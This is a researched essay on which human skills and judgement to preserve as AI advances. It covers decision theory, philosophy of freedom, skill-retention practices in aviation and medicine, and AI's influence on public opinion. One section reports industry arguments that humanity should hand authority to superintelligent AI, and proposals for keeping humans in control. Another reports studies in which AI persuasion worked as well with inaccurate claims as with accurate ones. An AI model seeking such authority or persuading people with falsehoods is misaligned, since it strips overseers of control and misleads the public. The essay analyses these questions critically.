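Empathy is an example of how hard such a claim is to test. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023), health professionals rated answers to questions from an online forum without knowing who had written them. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, but only 5% of the doctors' answers. The doctors were volunteers who wrote much shorter replies, and the raters were not the patients, but the study still shows that a machine can produce words that sound caring.

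Loaiza and Rigobon reply, as MIT Sloan reports, that AI may detect an emotion but a person can share the experience. Some evidence suggests that people care about this. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages from other people did, but less so when they knew an AI had written them. A robot cannot, by definition, provide human presence at a bedside. These parts of EPOCH describe what people value in one another, so they belong with the claim about what people ought to do themselves, not with predictions about what machines will fail at.

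Slides from June 2026 on the MIT Sloan (2026) website already list technical workarounds for several of AI's limits. For outcomes that depend on relationships, for example, developers can train several AI systems together to simulate the problem, though most solutions still need human input. The slides also describe the EPOCH capabilities as human but "not necessarily universally good". Hope, for instance, can lead a manager to keep spending money on a project that has already failed.

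Margondai and colleagues list human advantages that are easier to measure. In their 2026 review, people were still better than AI at long tasks, new problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from few examples and acting in the physical world. Parts of this list are already out of date.

The evidence on long tasks included a comparison in which people outscored AI by two to one when both had 32 hours for a research task. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. People's advantage now lies more in reliability than in length. Margondai and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's earlier results fitted a model in which AI is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. With a 27-hour horizon, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours would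 then be

0.5^(t/27).

The AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 24 minutes. Nobody has shown that the newest models still follow this curve, so these figures are only illustrative.

On new problems, Margondai and colleagues cite a set of visual puzzles that people solved in 62% of attempts, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, by the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, in November 2026. Claude had no existing proof to copy, so novelty alone does not stop AI. But a proof is unusual because a computer can check it, so this success is weaker evidence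 of how AI would handle an unfamiliar diplomatic crisis.

People are not reliably better than language models at knowing when they are wrong. The evidence for a human advantage comes from studies in 2024 and 2025, in which language models were overconfident whether or not they were right, but programmers in METR's study also misjudged how AI had affected their speed.

Models also still learn from far more text than a child hears, which matters most where few examples exist. Physical work may be people's most durable advantage for now, since robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the review. That makes plumbers harder to replace than mathematicians, which is not what most people mean by a human core. A list of things machines can't do may help someone choose a job for the next few years, but it is a poor guide to what people should always be able to do.

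### What people need in order to stay safe and free

In *Prediction Machines*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) split a decision into prediction, which estimates how likely each outcome is, and judgement, which determines how much each outcome matters. The division of labour they proposed does not depend on machines staying bad at anything in particular. Their technical paper *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018) defines judgement as the process of determining the payoffs. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning, which also includes deciding whether to trust the prediction.

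Their example is whether to carry an umbrella. If p is the chance of rain, it is worth taking one when

p × (cost of getting wet) > cost of carrying the umbrella.

Suppose carrying an umbrella is a $3 nuisance for someone and getting wet would cost them $20. They should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 15%. For someone walking to a job interview in their only suit, getting wet might cost $300, and the threshold drops to 1%. If the forecast is 5%, the first person should leave the umbrella at home and the second should take it. AI can supply the chance of rain, but that doesn't determine what carrying an umbrella or getting wet would cost each person.

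Better forecasts help people who know their costs. If it rains on 30% of days and there is no daily forecast, the person for whom getting wet costs $20 should carry the umbrella every day, which costs $3 a day. With a perfect forecast, they would carry it only on wet days, and the average cost would fall to 90 cents a day. Someone who had never considered whether getting wet was worse than carrying an umbrella could not use the forecast. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better prediction makes judgement more valuable.

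That is not always true. With a perfect forecast, it no longer matters whether getting wet costs $20 or $300, because both are more than $3. Judgement also takes effort, since someone has to think about the payoff in every situation that might arise. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) finds that prediction and judgement complement each other as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex settings, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it allows machines to make the decision. The designers of a driverless car, for example, have to decide how bad the outcomes would be in many possible situations before the car leaves the factory.

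Other decisions remain hard even with perfect prediction. Suppose an AI could tell the 84-year-old with a polyp, with certainty, that removing it would cause serious bleeding this week and that leaving it would lead to cancer in nine years. The patient would still have to decide which was worse.

Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that only humans provide judgement, because only humans can express the relative rewards of different actions. Language models can now suggest costs for almost any decision, and software can also infer them from what people do. For example, someone might take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20% but leave it when the chance is 10%. If carrying it costs them $3, getting wet must cost them between $15 and $30. An AI that knew this could decide for them whether to take the umbrella.

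The inference can be wrong, because this person may mind getting wet less than it seems but think the forecast is always too low. If they treat a forecast of 20% as a 40% chance, getting wet may cost them as little as $7.50. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. So someone has to choose what the AI assumes about how people reason.

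Past choices are also a poor guide to decisions that people make only once, such as whether to accept a risky operation. If someone has followed the AI's advice for years, their past choices partly reflect the AI's weighting of possible harms rather than their own. For other decisions, it is unclear whose weighting should count. A hospital's records show what its doctors chose, which may differ from what its patients would have wanted.

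This leaves people with the power to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, and to change that decision later. To use that power, they have to work out what they want, find out whether the machine is acting on it, and correct or stop the machine if it isn't. They also have to cope while it is off. Not everyone needs all of these abilities. Few patients can read a mammogram, but a country needs some people who can and who don't work for the company that makes the software.

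Wood and Rebera add that judgement may be a finite resource. Someone who has to weigh every small recommendation will have less attention for the serious ones. This is a reason to require a person for only a small number of decisions.

If AI became extremely reliable, many of these abilities might no longer seem worth maintaining. That could be true of emergency skills such as navigating by radio beacon. The case is weaker for the ability to check whether a system is reliable, because without it nobody could know that the other abilities had become unnecessary.

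Reliability also doesn't settle whether people are free. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave's good treatment depends on the master's goodwill. On this view, people would be in a similar position if an AI gave them everything they wanted but they could not overrule it. People already depend on pharmacists and pilots, but they can complain, sue, or elect a government that changes the rules. This kind of freedom depends more on institutions than on each person's skill, though the institutions need staff who understand what they regulate.

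The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that this understanding could disappear. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. He presents this as a fear rather than a finding. Most people have never understood the financial system, but it would be new if regulators didn't understand it either.

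### What people ought to do themselves

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to this question through ELIZA, a program he published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could one day treat patients.

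In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that a computer can perform, from choosing, which draws on values and the experience of being human. He argued that computers should not do some work, including psychotherapy and judging court cases, even if they could. He reported that the AI pioneer John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene, because a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

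His argument relies on the judge and the defendant both living human lives. That may matter a great deal to the defendant, but it doesn't guarantee good treatment, since many judges have been cruel to people whose lives they could easily have imagined.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for thought that involves commitment. A person with judgement in this sense cares whether their beliefs are true and takes responsibility for acting on them. A computer can process a description of a patient, but nothing is at stake for it if the patient dies. Smith leaves open whether a machine could ever have judgement, but he argues that existing methods won't produce it. He also worries that people will come to accept reckoning as the standard for their own thinking.

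Accuracy tests could not confirm or refute this, because a system that only reckons might give the same verdicts as a wise judge. Someone who cares only about the verdicts would see no loss in using it.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral skills need practice, as other skills do, so people may lose them when machines take over the work. A son who looks after his frail mother may learn patience, and learn to notice needs that she won't mention. If a robot looks after her instead, she may be comfortable, but he misses that practice and may be worse at caring for anyone else. Vallor also allows that machines could improve moral skill. A robot that did the lifting and washing might leave an exhausted carer with more patience. Little direct evidence exists either way, partly because there is no agreed test of unassisted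 moral skill.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum offer a way to protect abilities without requiring people to use them. They judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat. By the same reasoning, someone who can write a letter but lets AI do it has lost nothing important, while someone who has no alternative to AI is worse off.

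In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that a government should secure for everyone up to a minimum level. One is practical reason, the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and plan for it. Another is control over one's environment, which includes taking part in politics. Practical reason is especially risky to give up because people need it to decide what else to hand over to AI.

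This approach is harder to apply to skills, because a person who never writes may lose the ability to write, whereas a person who fasts for a day can still eat. A government that wants adults to keep a capability may therefore have to encourage them to use it. Nussbaum accepts some compulsion for children, such as mandatory schooling. Compelling adults is much harder to justify outside licensed professions such as medicine.

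### Objections to a protected core

Lists of core capacities tend to be vague. Ranking job applicants could count as prediction, judgement or ethics, and EPOCH doesn't say which part of the work a recruiter must keep. The labels also change, with one group in the June 2026 slides appearing as "openness" in one place and "opinion" in another. Vagueness helps professions that want to keep out competition, since almost any expert can describe their work as a matter of judgement.

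The lists may also reflect the culture of the people who write them. Some families consider it a duty to care for elderly parents in person, while others see paying for a good professional as equally loving. Nussbaum deliberately kept her list general so that each country could fill in the details. Sen declined to endorse any fixed list because he thought public discussion should decide what to include, which raises the question of who gets to take part.

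Some lists of core capacities are also paternalistic. It is paternalistic, for example, to tell a man with dyslexia who dictates his letters to an AI that writing builds character. Nussbaum and Sen sensibly answer that he should have the chance to learn but may decline it. That answer works for private choices, but it doesn't cover people who make decisions for others.

The most serious objection to protecting a core of human capacity is that doing so may harm other people. In the kidney medicine trial, GPT-5 alone listed the right diagnosis in about 20 more cases per 100 than doctors who could see its suggestions. The gap would probably be smaller in a real clinic, but anyone who wants doctors to decide regardless of accuracy should be willing to explain the missed diagnoses to the patients.

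It matters whether the people who bear the risk have agreed to it. A patient might reasonably choose a human doctor and accept a greater risk of error. But pedestrians don't choose who drives the cars around them, so a driver's wish to stay in practice is a weak reason to allow more dangerous driving.

In some cases, though, people care about something else more than accuracy. Suppose an AI could perfectly predict the result of every election. Cancelling the vote and installing the predicted winner would produce the same government and save money. Most people would still object, because citizens authorise a government by voting, and a correct prediction can't substitute for that.

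### The public argument of 2026

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to the Catholic World News report *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His position relies mainly on what people ought to do themselves, since a person is still responsible for a killing when a machine aims better. People who don't share his religion can accept that part of the argument, as Wood and Rebera's secular version shows.

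A dispute among AI companies followed in November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once driverless cars are safer. If they are right, the core of human capacity is whatever machines can't yet do well, and it could shrink to nothing. Mills relied on unnamed sources, so the report is evidence that some staff hold this view, but not of how many.

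The comparison with driverless cars supports a weaker conclusion than its defenders want. It supports letting a machine drive if the machine predicts and steers better than a person, but the passenger still chooses the destination. Handing over authority would let the machine make that choice too.

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which suggests that some things should stay human regardless of accuracy.

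Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). According to Castro, Amodei compared AI rule to autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient. Axios stood by its report.

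His distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because many small tasks can add up to governing. If thousands of employers screen applicants with the same AI model, it completes one task at a time, but its combined results strongly affect who gets work. It would have gained that influence without a vote and without anyone noticing when it happened.

Rival executives defended human control in broader terms. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", Castro reports. Neither remark makes clear whether people should keep control because AI might fail, because they would otherwise lose their freedom, or because self-government is valuable in itself. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman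 of Microsoft agreed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. All four executives sell AI, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were more specific on 30 November, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal relies on the claim about safety and freedom. The post doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to enforce it, or specify what would happen to a company that broke it.

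OpenAI suggests measuring AI's progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity describes only the model, so setting a limit on AI's abilities relative to people's also requires some measure of people. If people are losing skills they need to monitor AI, the gap between its abilities and theirs could widen even while the model stays the same.

Others in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over people permanently.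 He didn't prefer that outcome, but he saw no alternative and feared extinction more. He may already agree that self-government is valuable, so to change his mind he would need to see a practical way of keeping it, not another argument for its value.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and says elected governments should shape AI's future. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and uses that benefit the public.

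Burnham's case relies mostly on safety and freedom, but "always" would keep people in control even if AI one day proved safer without them. Only an argument about what people ought to do themselves could justify that. His immediate concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, and that Amodei thinks self-improvement may need limits. The engineers who supervise that work will have to recognise mistakes in code they mostly no longer write, and none of the four guardrails covers how they would keep that skill.

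## Which practices preserve skill and judgement?

Practice takes time, so anyone whose work AI now does, including engineers who supervise AI-written code, first has to decide which skills are worth keeping.

### Which skills are worth the cost?

A simple rule is to practise without AI when

q × L > c.

Here q is the chance that a person will need the unaided skill in a given year, L is the loss they would avoid by having it, and c is the cost of a year's practice.

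Suppose, using invented figures, that an airline pilot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to fly by hand in a serious emergency because the automation has failed. A crash would cost $1 billion, counting the lives lost, and practice lowers the chance of a crash in such an emergency from 15% to 5%. Practice therefore reduces the expected loss in an emergency by $100 million (L), which works out to $100,000 a year (q × L). If simulator sessions cost $10,000 a year, the pilot should practise.

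An accountant rarely needs to prepare accounts by hand, but practising may still be worthwhile because the software can make errors. Suppose two days of practice a year cost $1,000 in working time. If there is a 5% chance each year that the software is down at a deadline, and being able to work without it would save $2,000 in late fees, q × L is $100, so outages alone don't justify the practice. If there is also a 10% chance each year of a $50,000 error that only an accountant who had kept practising would notice, q × L for that error is $5,000. Preparing a few accounts by hand would then be worthwhile, provided that it keeps the accountant good at noticing errors.

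In practice q is hard to estimate, and it changes. Surgeons need to open the abdomen less often now that keyhole surgery has improved. In *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges, the physician Robert Wachter says he no longer knows how to read a map, "and that's fine". An organisation may also need only a few people with a given skill. A firm with 50 accountants doesn't need all of them to be able to work by hand, though relying on one would be risky.

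The rule leaves out skills that people value for their own sake. Someone who enjoys drawing has a reason to draw even if q is zero, and a son who looks after his mother has reasons beyond staying in practice in case a robot breaks down.

### Scheduled work without AI

Airlines have decades of experience keeping people in practice. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. On ordinary flights, regulators mostly recommend hand-flying rather than require it. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted airline policies to encourage hand-flying. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines recommended practices for it, and *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the EU regulator EASA, describes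 its recommendations as "not mandatory".

Draft FAA guidance, quoted in AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*, warned that pilots who get too little hand-flying may not be good enough at it when they suddenly have to take over. It is less clear how much practice they need. A notice from the FAA (2022) mentions quotas such as ten hours a month, but with the condition "unless based on scientific evidence". Practising with passengers on board also carries some risk. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, recommends that airlines formally assess that risk before setting their policies.

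Pilots may need more practice at keeping track of the flight than at flying by hand. In Casner's simulator study, pilots still steered fairly well but had more trouble keeping track of the flight. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but leaves the navigation computer on practices steering but not navigating. The FAA's guidance also covers monitoring the flight and managing the automated systems.

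Ong and colleagues, who include eye doctors and airline safety staff, propose similar rules for medicine. Doctors would do a minimum amount of work without AI, and hospitals would measure how well they did it. Where AI has become routine, hospitals would also occasionally switch it off without warning. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its human graders regularly, but most doctors have no similar tests after their specialist exams.

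Nobody has tested whether scheduled breaks from AI keep doctors skilled. In two of the colonoscopy studies, one Japanese and one Polish, doctors alternated between working with and without AI, but unaided detection fell only in the Polish study. Neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so neither can show how much the unaided work helped.

### Leaving some tasks to people

In ride-hailing and logistics, software already decides who does which task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest using such decisions to protect skill. An AI system would occasionally give people tasks it would normally give to another AI, purely to keep those people in practice. This is meant to avoid the problem Bainbridge described in plant operators.

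For junior staff, the system would track what each person can do and choose tasks slightly beyond it. AI could supply a template at first and withdraw the help as the junior improved. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that experts who judge AI's work should have to write down their reasons or say how the decision might go wrong.

They report no experiment, and the deliberate inefficiency adds errors when the AI is more accurate than the person. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases a week and gets 5% of them wrong, while a person would get 10% wrong. Giving the person 50 of those cases adds an average of 2.5 errors a week. That may be acceptable for expense claims but not for cancer scans. Having the AI review the person's answers before anyone acts on them reduces the added errors and still gives the person practice.

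### Answering before the AI does

People can commit to their own answer in every case before they see the AI's. Arthur Lazarus, a professor of psychiatry quoted by AAMC, gives this basic recommendation: "Do the work first, consult AI second."

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including answering first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

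Answering first therefore seems to protect people from bad advice, but also to make them reject some good advice. Doctors in the kidney medicine trial answered first and rarely gave up a correct answer, but they often rejected a good correction. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly and found a small advantage for seeing the AI's answer first, which could be due to chance.

None of these experiments measured skill months later, but there is some reason to expect a benefit. Richland, Kornell and Kao found in 2009 that students who attempted questions about a text before reading it did better on a later test, even on questions they had got wrong at first.

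The closest evidence involving AI comes from *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025). Biology students using a practice system had to explain each answer and state their confidence in it before they got AI feedback. They reported using the same habits in their real exams, but these self-reports do not show that answering first made them better at biology.

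### Feedback and coaching

Learners need practices that build skill in the first place. Bastani's hint-giving tutor did not cause the harm that the open chatbot did. Other researchers have compared different kinds of help.

Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025), in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, ran a trial with 329 students on a university design and programming course. For a semester, the students wrote study materials, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI commented on their drafts. One randomly chosen group got direct instructions, such as to lengthen the shorter wrong options. Another got prompts to reflect, for example on whether the question made sense without the options. A third got a mixture of the two.

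Students revised 12.1% of drafts after reflective prompts alone, 21.1% after direct instructions and 27.5% after a mixture of the two, though the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. The finished work was about equally good in all three groups. The researchers did not test what students could do without the feedback, so the trial shows which comments students act on, which may not be the ones they learn most from.

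Students also rarely use optional help. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), students who could ask an AI for help with a draft did so only 1% of the time. Compared with that group, students who simply received comments made about 0.24 more revisions per draft, and those whom the system prompted to choose which comments to act on made about 0.6 more. This is a problem for the learning modes that AI developers now offer, which give hints instead of answers but only if students switch them on. Fan found no evaluation published by mid-2026 of whether any of these modes improves learning.

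AI can also coach people by commenting after they have done the task. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 US adults to comfort an AI that played someone in distress, for example after losing a job. Each person had three four-minute text conversations. Between conversations, some people got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some got both and some got neither. Another AI then scored the conversations, adding points for behaviour such as acknowledging feelings and deducting points for things like unwanted advice.

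Compared with no coaching, the videos raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. The coach gave no help during the conversations, so people had improved at doing the task themselves. They rarely copied its suggested sentences. But the test came within minutes and a machine played the person in distress, so it is unclear whether the gain would last or help them support a grieving friend.

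The improvement was also less widespread than the average suggests. About 22% of people with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those without it. When independent raters compared pairs of conversations, they tended to prefer the one with the higher score. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the raters' choices suggests about 58% for a gain of that size.

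Coaching has also helped in medicine. *Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training* (Cheng, 2026) reports a study in which medical students who practised on an AI platform did better in a clinical exam than students who did not. Wachter suggests that tools for practising doctors should periodically test or coach them instead of only giving answers.

### When should learners start using AI?

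In *Nature Medicine* in May 2026, Ke and colleagues proposed training doctors in three stages, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* summarises. Trainees first become competent without AI, then learn when to doubt it, and finally use it under supervision. Nan Liu, a member of the team, told Cottingham (*Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, 2026) that students in the middle stage would find and correct AI's errors. *From authoring to editing* describes a way to do this with patient notes. Trainees review an AI-drafted note, rate how thoroughly they think they caught its errors, and then find out how many they caught.

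Ke and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has no direct evidence from medical training. The patent-lawyer trial supports it indirectly to some extent, because seniors seemed to learn from using AI and juniors on average did not. The customer-support agents are a counterexample, because the AI that apparently taught them helped novices most.

Some medical schools introduce AI early. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati told Cottingham that students there do AI exercises from their first year. When students began handing in reflective assignments written by ChatGPT, Turner adapted an AI coach to lead them through the reflection. Early use may conflict less than it seems with delaying AI, because a student who interviews an AI patient still has to do the reasoning. A school could allow such interviews in the first stage of training while forbidding AI that supplies the diagnosis.

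Tsim and colleagues object to moving a whole class through fixed stages, because a student may be ready to use AI for one task and not for another. They would have students sort each task by what the student and the AI can already do, and would keep some tasks for human teachers. This approach is also untested, and it requires students to judge their own ability, which beginners tend to overestimate.

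### Why good practices may not spread

People notice the time practice takes more easily than the skill they are losing. METR's programmers avoided working without AI even when METR paid them, and people in Buçinca's experiment disliked the designs that protected them best. A company that sells AI therefore has a reason to omit such features or leave them switched off.

Employers pay for the practice but may not get the benefit. In the accountant's case, noticing the software's errors was worth $5,000 a year. Suppose clients would bear 70% of the loss from missed errors, and there is a 50% chance that the accountant will have moved to another firm before the skill is needed. Practice is then worth only $750 to the employer, less than the $1,000 it costs. AI also saves time immediately, while the damage from lost skill may take years to appear. The Next Web reports that Ford has been rehiring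 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong.

Employers could set aside some paid time for unaided work and exclude it from speed targets. Schools could give more weight to supervised exams, so that students have a reason to do their own homework. According to The Next Web, the research firm Gartner predicted that half of organisations worldwide would require skills tests without AI through 2026.

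Professional bodies can do more, because a rule that applies to everyone does not put careful firms at a disadvantage. They could require professionals to pass regular tests without AI to keep their licences. Unlike limiting AI's accuracy, this would still give patients the best advice available. So far, medical bodies have focused more on using AI well. For example, AAMC's *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* sets out the skills learners need to use AI safely and responsibly, which are different from the skills they need to work without it.

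Such a test has to cover the skills that fade. Wachter points out that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, but the mistakes Casner's pilots made suggest that regular testing does not preserve every skill.

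## Does diverse public participation change how AI is steered?

A licensing body can decide which skills its members must keep, but AI developers decide how the tools behave, including whether a chatbot gives a student hints or answers. Public participation lets people outside those firms take part in these decisions. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. Some unions and legislatures have gone further, making rules that companies must obey.

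### Why a crowd needs independent judgement

People from different backgrounds notice different problems. A team of developers who all speak fluently may never find out that their voice assistant interrupts people who stutter. A large group can also be more accurate than any of its members, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much more accurate in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right is

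P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), added up from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. This comes to about 98%. If all 101 people copy one adviser who is right 60% of the time, the group is right only 60% of the time, however many people vote.

Even a little copying makes a majority vote much less accurate. Suppose 21 people copy the adviser and the other 80 judge for themselves. If the adviser is right, the majority almost certainly is too. If the adviser is wrong, at least 51 of the 80 have to be right to outvote the copiers, which happens about 28% of the time. With an adviser who is right 60% of the time, the group is therefore right about 71% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28).

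If everyone copies an AI that is right 90% of the time, the group does better than any member would alone, but worse than a majority vote of 101 people judging independently. If the AI is right 99% of the time, copying it beats the independent vote. The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than its members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 101 people has only a 40% chance of being right, an independent majority is right about 2% of the time.

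Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a chatbot gives safe advice about drug doses. How blunt the chatbot should be is partly a matter of taste, and a diverse group is useful there for showing what different people want. Independent judgement matters for both kinds of question, because people who repeat an AI's opinion about how AI should behave tell the developer nothing it couldn't have learned by asking the AI.

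### Do shared AI tools make people more alike?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many people now consult the same AI in private. They may think they have reached their views separately, and an organiser counting their votes would have no way to tell whether they had.

Consulting several AI models helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

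Models also give similar answers to open-ended requests, though researchers disagree about how similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. About 80% of the answers mentioned a river, but the rest included many other images, such as a pickpocket and a glacier.

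Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to how the earlier study measured similarity. It treated two answers as convergent if they scored above 0.8 on a similarity scale, but between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored that high. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as that, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected answers from people for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would have been more original.

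There is some evidence that people who write with AI produce more similar work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT made stories more creative individually but less varied as a group. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes an experiment in which Indian participants who used AI to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like Americans' essays, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols.

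Similar writing doesn't always mean similar opinions, but AI can influence both. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

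An AI's effect on public discussion depends on what it is designed to do. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed divisive political topics in small groups while an AI suggested messages. Suggestions designed to help people relate to each other kept the conversation positive even in groups whose members disagreed strongly. A tool like this could help people with different views stay in the same discussion, which any diverse public consultation needs.

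### How easily can an AI change people's minds?

AI can be very effective when it is used to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a political issue by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win cash prizes. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, the AI increased charity donations by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with donations from people who had chatted about something else.

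The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could rarely tell when the AI or person they were talking to had made something up.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance.

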